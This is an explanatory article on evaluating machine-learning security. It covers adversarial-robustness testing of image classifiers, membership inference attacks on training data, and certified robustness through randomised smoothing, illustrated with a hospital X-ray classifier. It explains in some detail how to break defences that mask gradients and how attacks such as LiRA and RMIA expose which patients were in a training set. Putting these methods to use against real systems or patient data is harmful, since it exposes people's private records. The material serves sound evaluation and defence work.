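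Trying both untargeted and targeted attacks also helps. An untargeted attack lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, while a targeted attack raises its confidence in a particular wrong label. The untargeted goal is easier in theory, but running a targeted attack once for each wrong label sometimes finds adversarial examples for more images.

### Counting the survivors

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly and every attack, from every starting point, has failed on it. Suppose attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4 of ten, and attack B on images 4 to 6. Attack A alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%. Taking the worst result for each image gives 40%, which is the figure to report.

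The documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, includes a small demonstration, reproduced on the software-index page Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, in which a model labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 of them correct, or 58%. A better version of PGD leaves 27, and the same method with a different loss then causes one more error, so robust accuracy falls to 52%. With only 50 images, the standard error is about seven percentage points. The same model scores 59.53% on the full benchmark. Using the whole test set of 10,000 images reduces the standard error to about half a point, but it does not reduce the error from using a weak attack.

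### How an evaluation goes wrong

The most common failure is gradient masking, as in the earlier malware detector, whose rounded output has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the output, but substitutes a smoother function when computing the gradient. For the detector, the attacker can treat the rounded output as x when computing the gradient. The slope is then 1, so the attacker lowers x from 0.54 to 0.48, and the file passes. The same method works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it, because the cleaned image is close to the original.

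Other defences add randomness to each prediction, for example by resizing the image at random. A gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradients from many draws and follow that average to find an input that fools the model under most of them. The number of possible draws may be very large, but a moderate sample is often enough. Researchers testing such a defence also have to define a successful attack, because if an altered image fools the model on half of the draws, a clinic that is allowed to resubmit it will soon fool the model.

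Testing a model with the same attack used to train it is another mistake. A model can learn to resist one attack, for instance by distorting its gradients near each training image, and remain vulnerable to others. Running several nearly identical attacks hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and an older attack that is the same except that it lacks the random start.

An attack may ignore part of the defence. If a system combines a classifier with a detector for suspicious inputs, the attacker has to get past both, so the loss has to include both. An attack on the classifier alone produces inputs that the detector catches, which makes the system look robust even though the attack didn't test the two parts together.

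Most of these faults can be detected. Carlini and colleagues recommend checks based on the principle that giving an attacker more power should never make the attack less successful.

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | The attack never fools the model on fewer images | The search gets stuck |
| Remove the limit on the budget | The attack always succeeds | The attack or its code does not work |
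| Double the number of steps | The result stays the same | The attack had not converged |
| Replace one step with many | The attack does at least as well | A bug, or steps that are too large |
| Run attacks that use no gradients, or that come from another model | They rarely succeed where the gradient attack fails | Masked gradients |
| Try many random changes of the full permitted size | They do worse than the gradient attack | The gradient attack misses easy cases |
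| Fix the random numbers in a randomised defence | The attack succeeds | Something other than the randomness is blocking the attack |
| Remove the defence and attack the same model | The attack succeeds | Some other part of the model is blocking the attack |

The check on raising the budget works because an attacker allowed changes of up to 8/255 can reuse any change within 4/255. Large budgets also cap robust accuracy. At b = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and a model can give that grey only one label. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%, so a paper that reports 30% at this budget used a faulty attack.

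Attacks that don't use gradients can also miss adversarial examples. Some need the model's probabilities, so a defence that rounds them also stops these attacks. Others use only the final label, which makes them harder to block by accident but much slower. It is not unusual for them to need more than 100,000 queries for one image. In 2019, randomised defences stopped most attacks of both kinds.

Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could pass every check on their list, while some of the strongest defences might not.

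### Nine defences, then thirteen

Two studies made these failures hard to dismiss as isolated mistakes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. They kept each attack within the defence's own stated threat model. This restriction matters because a defence that claims to withstand only ℓ2 changes up to 1.5 has not failed if a larger change breaks it.

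Seven of the nine defences relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. A defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs had 0% accuracy under attack. Another, which first altered each CIFAR-10 image to make it more probable under a generative model, had 9%. The partly defeated defence kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

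Both of the remaining defences used adversarial training, which means running an attack on the training images and teaching the model to label the altered versions correctly. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. RobustBench currently lists 44.04% for that defence at 8/255, so later attacks have lowered its measured accuracy only slightly.

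Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their papers. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry then examined thirteen newer defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defences' inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively, but all thirteen still failed. One defence kept only the k largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This makes the output jump at many points, so the gradient is a poor guide to the wider slope. When Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope by averaging over many nearby inputs, robust accuracy on one version of the model fell to 0.16%.

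The result shows that peer review at these conferences had missed the problem, and that an evaluation labelled "adaptive" could still be inadequate. It cannot be used to estimate what share of defences in general would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety. They found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

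### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020, Croce and Hein instead automated as much as they could. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four and presents the set as a response to the advice of Carlini and colleagues. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong labels with a loss that divides the gap between two scores by the spread of the highest ones, so multiplying all scores by 100 does not change the loss. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. Square Attack changes random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it.

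Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, often by more than ten points, according to *AUTO-ART*, a survey by the independent researcher Talluri (2026). AutoAttack is still stronger than plain PGD on recent models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack. For eleven of them, robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD. The choice of attack can also change how models rank. One model had higher robust accuracy than another under PGD (48.4% vs. 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% vs. 43.1%).

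RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack and publishes most of them. It ranks models by the lowest known robust accuracy for each, which sometimes comes from a different attack. Its maintainers restrict which defences they accept so that a fixed test is meaningful. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The detector with the rounded output would break the first rule, and random resizing would break the second. The maintainers argue that defences outside these rules often only obstruct gradient attacks, unless they come with a proven guarantee.

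As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Of 10,000 test images, the model labels 9,368 correctly, and the attacks fool it on 1,997 of those. A model without a defence labels 94.78% correctly but drops to 0% under attack. At the end of 2020, the top entry in an earlier version of RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, so the record rose by about eight points in more than five years. The current leader, from 2024, was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also links recent records to more data and larger models, and notes that running an attack throughout training takes a lot of computation.

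For ImageNet, the best entry in the benchmark's documentation has a robust accuracy of 59.68% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a clean accuracy of 78.62%. The budget for CIFAR-10 is twice as large, so the two robust accuracies don't show which task is harder to defend. Both may understate what is now possible, because the leaderboard depends largely on researchers submitting their models and its CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the leaderboard's code as 31 March 2025.

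### Flawed attack code

Two researchers can name the same attack and still run different tests because they use different software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttackBench, a benchmark for testing the attacks themselves. It ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same computation budget, which counted both runs of the network and gradient computations.

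For each attack, AttackBench plots a curve of how robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. It then builds a second curve from the lowest robust accuracy that any of the attacks reached at each budget. The closer an attack's curve is to this second curve, the higher its "optimality", on a scale from 0 to 100%. A score of 100% means that no tested attack did better at any budget, but an untested one still might, so the score cannot show that the attack found the true worst case.

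The self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the software library AdvLib, but an attack with the same name scored 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some other implementations crashed or mixed up the label numbering. A weak implementation makes a defence look better, so the defence's developers have little reason to suspect a fault.

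Cinà and colleagues also found that only a few attacks did consistently well on both image collections. Some of the same researchers developed one of these attacks, σ-zero, but others can check the ranking using the benchmark's fixed rules. Studies should report the library, its version and all settings along with the attack's name. Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing new attacks first on a defence already known to be broken, because an attack that fails there is itself faulty.

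### What a fixed test still misses

AutoAttack is very accurate for ordinary networks with adversarial training. For eleven entries on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the defence's inventors had also run a stronger attack, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack's errors are larger for models that add an unusual component to an already robust network. For each model, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result alongside the best known result, which includes later and more specific attacks. Four entries from its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards can be compared with the models they were built on.

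| Added component | Original model, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse removes small variations from a network's internal values, and a neural ODE block computes a layer's output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, each addition seems to improve the original model by 1 to 5 points, but under the more specific attacks, all four modified models score slightly below the original. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced the awkward gradients with smoother ones, as with the rounded detector. For the neural ODE, they made adversarial examples on the original model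 and transferred them to the modified one.

Once everybody knows the test, developers can also tune a defence to it, perhaps without meaning to. The RobustBench maintainers acknowledge this risk and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. In 2020 they argued that one could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if the models met their restrictions, but the later documentation more cautiously says "mostly without".

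Talluri cites further cases from other work. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had looked strong because researchers computed the defences' gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. RobustBench's restrictions exclude most defences of this kind from its leaderboard, so its ranking does not help anyone judge them.

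A test that uses a single norm and budget leaves out every other kind of change. In a study that Talluri describes, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst combination for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Natural changes can also hurt a model that does well on the leaderboard. The RobustBench documentation reports a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, in which an undefended model labelled 74.4% correctly and three models with adversarial training labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption. A hospital that worries about both poor scans and dishonest clinics would therefore have to test for each separately.

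## Measuring leakage by membership inference

In the hospital's other threat model, an outsider has a patient's X-ray and wants to know whether the hospital trained its classifier on it. To measure this risk, researchers run a membership inference attack on records whose membership they already know and count the correct guesses. The result depends on the strength of the attack and on how researchers summarise the guesses. For years, many papers used a summary that hid the worst leaks.

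### From pooled DNA to learned models

Membership inference began in genetics. Studies of inherited disease measure DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ. Many studies published only how common each variant was among all participants, partly to hide who took part. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that someone with a person's DNA profile can use these frequencies to tell whether that person took part.

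Suppose a position has two variants, A and B. Everyone carries two copies, so a person's share of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. Call this share Y, the share of A in the study group M, and the share in a reference population of similar ancestry R. For each position, the attacker computes

D = |Y − R| − |Y − M|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the study group than to the reference population. For an outsider, D should average zero over many positions. A participant pulls M slightly towards their own Y at every position, so their average is above zero. The test divides the average by its standard error.

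In a group of 100 people with R = 0.30, a participant with two copies of A raises the expected M from 0.300 to 0.307. Chance differences between the group and the population are typically about 0.03, so a single position reveals almost nothing. Averaged over 50,000 independent positions, however, the chance error shrinks to about 0.00014, while a participant's average effect stays near 0.003. Real positions are partly correlated, which narrows the margin.

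Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA they had mixed in the laboratory. In mixtures of more than 40 people, it identified everyone present, including people who contributed about 0.2% of the DNA, and never flagged anyone who was absent. In two-person mixtures, it also flagged the contributors' parents and children. Each large mixture left only about 40 absent people to test, too few to show that the method's false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000.

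Shokri and colleagues brought the question to machine learning in 2017. They used a learning algorithm to find the test:

1. The attacker trains several shadow models, each on a random part of the attacker's own data.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its members and with other records, and labels every output "member" or "non-member".
3. The attacker trains another classifier to predict that label from the output and the record's class.
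4. The attacker queries the target model with the record in question and passes the output to this classifier.

Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack that needs no shadow models. Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the attacker calls a record a member if its loss is below a threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) later ran both attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The loss threshold was right on 59.4% of the images and the shadow-model attack on 59.6%, so training shadow models seemed to gain the attacker almost nothing.

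### Why average accuracy misleads

Those percentages are balanced accuracies, which average the attacker's success on members and on non-members:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

Suppose two attackers test all 40,000 X-rays in the hospital's pool, half of which are members. The cautious one names very few patients as members, and the reckless one names half the pool.

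| | Cautious attacker | Reckless attacker |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.45% | 60% |
| Members named | 200 | 12,000 |
| Non-members named | 20 | 8,000 |
| Share of named patients who are members | 91% | 60% |

The cautious attacker's balanced accuracy is barely better than chance. But when this attacker names a patient, the hospital almost certainly used that patient's X-ray in training, whereas the reckless attacker's claims are little better than guesses. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

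The loss threshold attack does badly by this standard. Carlini and colleagues examined the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, and found that only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. Some images are so easy that any decent model gives them a low loss, whether or not it was trained on them. The attack's 60% accuracy came largely from correctly classifying non-members, which rarely harms anyone.

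Many papers report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. More than half of a typical AUC comes from false positive rates above 50%, which are useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible.

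Precision, the share of named records that are members, also depends on how common members are. If the hospital's 20,000 training patients are mixed with 1,980,000 others, the cautious attacker still names 200 members but now also names 1,980 non-members, and precision falls from 91% to 9%. To get back to 91%, the attacker would need a false positive rate of 0.001%. True and false positive rates do not change with the mix, so they are better for comparing attacks. The harm to a named patient, however, depends on precision.

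### The likelihood ratio attack

A loss threshold treats every record alike, although some are much harder to classify than others. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues instead compares the target model's output with what models usually output for the same record. It has five steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of data, with the record in half of the samples.
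2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence p in the record's correct label, and rescale it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record (IN) and another to the values from models that did not (OUT).
4. Compute φ for the target model.
5. Divide the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve. Call the record a member if this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

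The rescaling spreads out confidences clustered near 1. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. Unlike the raw confidences and losses, the rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution.

This example uses two of the hospital's X-rays, one of an ordinary clear chest and one showing an unusual implant. It also uses four normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

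| | Ordinary X-ray | X-ray with implant |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ of OUT models | 5.0 (confidence 99.3%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Average φ of IN models | 5.5 (99.6%) | 3.0 (95%) |
| φ of the hospital's model | 5.3 (99.5%) | 3.0 (95%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.03 | about 3,000 |

With equal standard deviations of 1, the ratio is e raised to half the difference between the squared distances to the two averages. For the implant this is e^((4² − 0²)/2) = e⁸, or about 3,000. The loss threshold would wrongly rank the ordinary X-ray as more likely to be a member, because the model is more confident about it. Under LiRA, the ordinary X-ray gives no information about membership, but a model is unlikely to classify the implant correctly with such confidence unless it trained on it.

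A ratio of 3,000 must be multiplied by the prior odds to give the odds of membership. If only 1% of candidates are members, the result is about 30 to 1. The ratio also relies on the normal curve being accurate four standard deviations from its centre, where a hundred or so shadow models provide no data. This assumption lets the attack reach low false positive rates. An attacker who only counts how many of N OUT models exceed the observed value cannot aim for a rate below 1/N.

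The Neyman–Pearson lemma partly supports LiRA's design, because it shows that no test has a higher true positive rate at a given false positive rate than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. But the lemma applies to the exact probabilities of the whole model, which nobody can compute. LiRA uses one output and estimated distributions, so a better attack may exist.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models to compare LiRA with earlier attacks. One of these, by Sablayrolles and colleagues, also adjusted for each record's difficulty but set its threshold near the midpoint of the IN and OUT averages.

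| Attack | CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10, true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100, true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four, but at a low false positive rate it was second only to LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members and 11.2% of CIFAR-100 members. On CIFAR-10, separate thresholds for each image raised LiRA's true positive rate from zero to 1.7%, rescaling raised it to 1.9%, the normal distributions raised it to 5.6%, and also querying the model with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

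The attacker does not need to copy the target model exactly. Shadow models trained on separate data from the same source worked just as well, and using a similar network architecture instead of the same one weakened the attack only slightly. Using data from a different source reduced the true positive rate. Among the training choices, guessing the wrong image alterations (such as mirroring or shifting) weakened the attack most.

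Overfitting also predicts vulnerability to membership inference less well than the simple attack of Yeom and colleagues suggested. Carlini and colleagues found models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, yet one was 100 times more vulnerable to LiRA than another.

### A cheaper attack

LiRA works much worse with fewer than 64 shadow models. A CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about 26 hours on one machine, but training a large commercial model 256 times to check its privacy is impractical. The attacker can reuse shadow models for many records by training each one on a random half of the records, but new records require new models. An offline version avoids this retraining by using only OUT models and measuring how unusually high the target's confidence is.

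Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the number of models needed by comparing each record with others. Their attack, RMIA, divides the target model's confidence in a record by the average confidence of a few reference models, which play the same role as shadow models. It then computes the same ratio for many random records from the population. The record's score is the share of those records whose ratio is lower than its own, by a set factor if required.

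The hospital's model has a confidence of 0.95 on the X-ray with the implant. If the reference models average 0.61, the ratio is 0.95/0.61 = 1.56. Most X-rays have a ratio near 1, so this one might beat 9,995 of 10,000 and score 0.9995. The ordinary X-ray has a ratio of 0.995/0.995 = 1.00 and would score somewhere in the middle. When the factor is 1, the threshold also sets the expected false positive rate, so labeling every record that scores above 0.999 a member should mislabel about 1 in 1,000 non-members.

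With a single reference model, RMIA found 1.19% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, while offline LiRA found 0.48%. With four models, RMIA found 2.91% and the full version of LiRA found 1.38%. On ImageNet, RMIA found only 0.45% of members with four models.

It is less clear which attack is stronger when computation is plentiful. Zarifzadeh and colleagues write that RMIA dominates earlier attacks at any computational budget. But with 254 models, their CIFAR-100 figures are 11.35% for RMIA and 10.85% for LiRA, and LiRA has the slightly higher AUC. The difference between the two percentages is much smaller than the variation between target models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites a later comparison in which LiRA found substantially more members than RMIA when the attacker could train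 more than 128 shadow models. An auditor who can train only a few models should use RMIA, and one who can train hundreds should run both.

The offline version of LiRA has also proved hard to reproduce. Carlini and colleagues reported that its true positive rate was at most 20% below that of the full attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the released code and got much weaker results, and cite two earlier papers that found the same. Jebreel and colleagues copied the original training setup and found 10.3% of CIFAR-10 members with the full attack and 3.3% with the offline version.

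Training a large model even a few extra times can be impractical. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), retraining was still the main obstacle to routine audits with such attacks as of September 2026.

### LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier tests made LiRA look stronger than it would be in practice. They kept the strong attacker with 256 shadow models but changed the target, the threshold and the share of members.

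The original CIFAR-10 setup produces models that are far too confident on their training data. Accuracy fell only modestly, from 99.9% on training images to 93.6% on test images, but the average test loss was 71 times the training loss. Jebreel and colleagues added common remedies for overfitting, such as stronger image alterations and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. They also tried transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large general dataset.

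| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | LiRA's true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| With remedies for overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| With transfer learning as well | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The better-trained models were more accurate and harder to attack. The ratio of the two losses closely tracked LiRA's success, so a developer can use it as a low-compute warning sign before training shadow models.

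The results also depend on how the threshold is set. Researchers usually set it using the target model's scores for known members and non-members, which the hospital can do when auditing its own model but an outsider cannot. When Jebreel and colleagues instead set the threshold from the shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate averaged 0.033% on models with the remedies for overfitting, or 33 times the target. Precision on these models averaged 91% if 10% of candidates were members and 67% if 1% were. With the original setup, it was still 95% when only 1% of candidates were members.

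Averaging precision over models flatters the attacker here, because a few models produced most of the false positives. Pooling the guesses on all the models, with a true positive rate of 0.224% and 10% members, gives a precision of

(0.1 × 0.224) / (0.1 × 0.224 + 0.9 × 0.033) ≈ 43%.

Using one shared variance for all records, instead of estimating it separately for each, kept the average false positive rate at 0.002%.

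Jebreel and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random numbers used in training and in splitting the data. At the 0.001% target, about half of the records flagged as vulnerable in either of any two runs were flagged in both. Over all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 different records at least once but only 367 every time. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. A hospital that wants to find and remove its most exposed X-rays should therefore rank them over several runs, since a list from a single run would miss many.

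These results weaken the case that an outsider could prove a particular patient's membership. However, the true positive rate of 0.5% is an average over all members, and a few of them may be much easier to identify.

### How defences were overrated

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how much the risk can vary between images. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and calculated LiRA's success separately for every image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate was about 4% across the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most vulnerable image.

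The two figures use different false positive rates. The usual rate is the share of all non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members of one model's training set. The rate for a single image is the share of models trained without that image that the attacker wrongly says were trained on it. A patient who asks whether an outsider could identify them needs the single-image rate.

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the difference with an absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing else. If the hospital used this defence on one of its 20,000 training patients, the leak would raise the true positive rate by only 0.005 percentage points. Adding more patients would make the defence look even better, although the exposed patient would still have no privacy.

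Training thousands of models for every test is impractical, so they suggest planting canaries, records chosen to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. For ordinary classifiers, images with random wrong labels work well, because a model can learn such a label only by memorising it. With 500 canaries and 64 models, a researcher gets 32,000 guesses, half of them on non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 errors. The 500 most vulnerable real images would be a poor substitute, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few, and their true positive rate was 63% as a result.

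They then re-examined five defences that come without a proven guarantee. Four were peer-reviewed methods that aim to protect privacy:

- HAMP changes the training and then replaces the model's confidences with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains a final model on predictions from earlier models, using for each record only those that did not train on it.
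- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images that a generator makes with the help of a model trained on the private data.

The fifth, self-supervised learning, first learns features from the images without using their labels and is not primarily a privacy method. All five reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage of these methods by about a factor of ten, partly because they averaged over all records and partly because they used weak attacks or did not adapt them to the defence. HAMP's random confidences disrupt any attack that relies on confidence, but an attacker can use the predicted labels, which HAMP does not change. The canaries must also suit the defence. Mislabelled canaries cannot measure leakage from the first stage of self-supervised learning, because that stage never uses labels. Nobody has a systematic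 way to find good canaries for a new defence.

The baselines were also unfair. Researchers often compare a new defence with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise to satisfy differential privacy. No earlier evaluation of the five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy, so the new defences looked much more useful. These comparisons did not show which method leaks less at the same accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to match the defences' accuracy. This required so little noise that DP-SGD's proven guarantee became meaningless, but it still resisted their attacks better than all five defences.

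This is strong evidence against the earlier evaluations. The evidence that DP-SGD is better is weaker because it comes from one dataset and, with so little noise, depends on particular attacks failing, as the claims for the other defences did.

### What a sound report contains

A reader should be able to tell from the report who the attacker was, how hard the researchers tried and which patients the figures describe. For the hospital's classifier, the report should therefore state the following:

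| Item | What the hospital should state |
|---|---|
| Records | How it drew members and non-members, and that both came from the same source |
| Target model | Accuracy and average loss on training and test data |
| Attack | Its name, code and settings, the number of shadow models and their data, and any changes made for the defence |
| Main result | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, the number of errors behind it, and the full curve on logarithmic axes |
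| Threshold | Whether it came from the target model or the shadow models, and the false positive rate that resulted |
| Most exposed patients | The same rates for canaries, and how the hospital chose them |
| Precision | The share of named patients who are members if members make up 50%, 10% or 1% of candidates |
| Variation | The spread over several target models and random seeds |
| Baselines | The undefended model and a DP-SGD model of similar accuracy |

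The number of non-members limits which false positive rates the hospital can report. Its pool has 20,000, so a rate of 0.1% means 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate. A rate of 0.001% would mean 0.2 errors, so an attacker tested on one model can meet that target only by making no errors. If the attacker makes no errors in 20,000 independent guesses, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.015%. To support a claim of 0.001%, it would need about 300,000 error-free guesses on non-members, such as 20,000 on each of 15 target models. Even that may be too few, because guesses about the same X-ray on different models are not fully independent.

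## Setting a proven bound beside the measured attack

More shadow models, restarts and guesses reduce the error in the measured damage, but only a proof can put an upper bound on the damage a stronger attack could do. The true damage lies between what attacks have achieved and the proven bound.

Suppose the clinic may make any change to an X-ray with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. The hospital attacks its classifier on the 1,000 clear X-rays, and 700 labels stay correct. For 550 of those, it also has a certificate. Robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%, and for the remaining 150 X-rays nobody knows whether a successful change exists. *LiST* (2026) writes the relation as

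certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack must be reported for the same model, budget and inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports 100% accuracy under attack and 70% certified accuracy in one comparison. The 100% covers only inputs the model labelled correctly before the attack, while mistakes and refusals to answer count as failures in the 70%. Part of the 30-point gap may therefore come from the different denominators. The attack was also fairly weak, because it only transferred adversarial examples from another model.

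### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to build a certifiable classifier from any existing one. The smoothed classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of an input, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label. The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every pixel.

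Let p be the probability that the original classifier labels a noisy copy of an X-ray "clear". With two classes and p above 0.5, the smoothed classifier's label stays "clear" for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

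The proof bounds how fast the vote can change as the attacker alters the X-ray. Any alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Nobody knows where in the cloud the copies labelled "pneumonia" lie, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. If 90% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 0.64 from the centre of the cloud. A change of length 0.4 moves the centre to within 0.24 of the boundary, and 68% of the copies are still labelled "clear". A change of 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote.

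Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody who knows only p can certify a larger radius. But a real network need not be the worst case consistent with p, so the smallest change that fools it may be larger than the certified radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common label.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
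3. Compute a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above 0.5, put it into the formula and return the label and radius. Otherwise, return no answer.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower limit on p is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If there are only 100 copies and 90 get the label, the limit falls to 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the label, the method cannot certify more than about 3.8σ.

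The original classifier also has to classify noisy images, so developers train it on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for an earlier smoothing method that limits the sum of all pixel changes to 0.5. Certified accuracy was 69.8% with noisy training images. It fell to 10.2% without them, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

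### What certificates cost

Smoothing costs accuracy. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

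A change of length 1.0 is small. It could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 256 each, or a single pixel by its full range.

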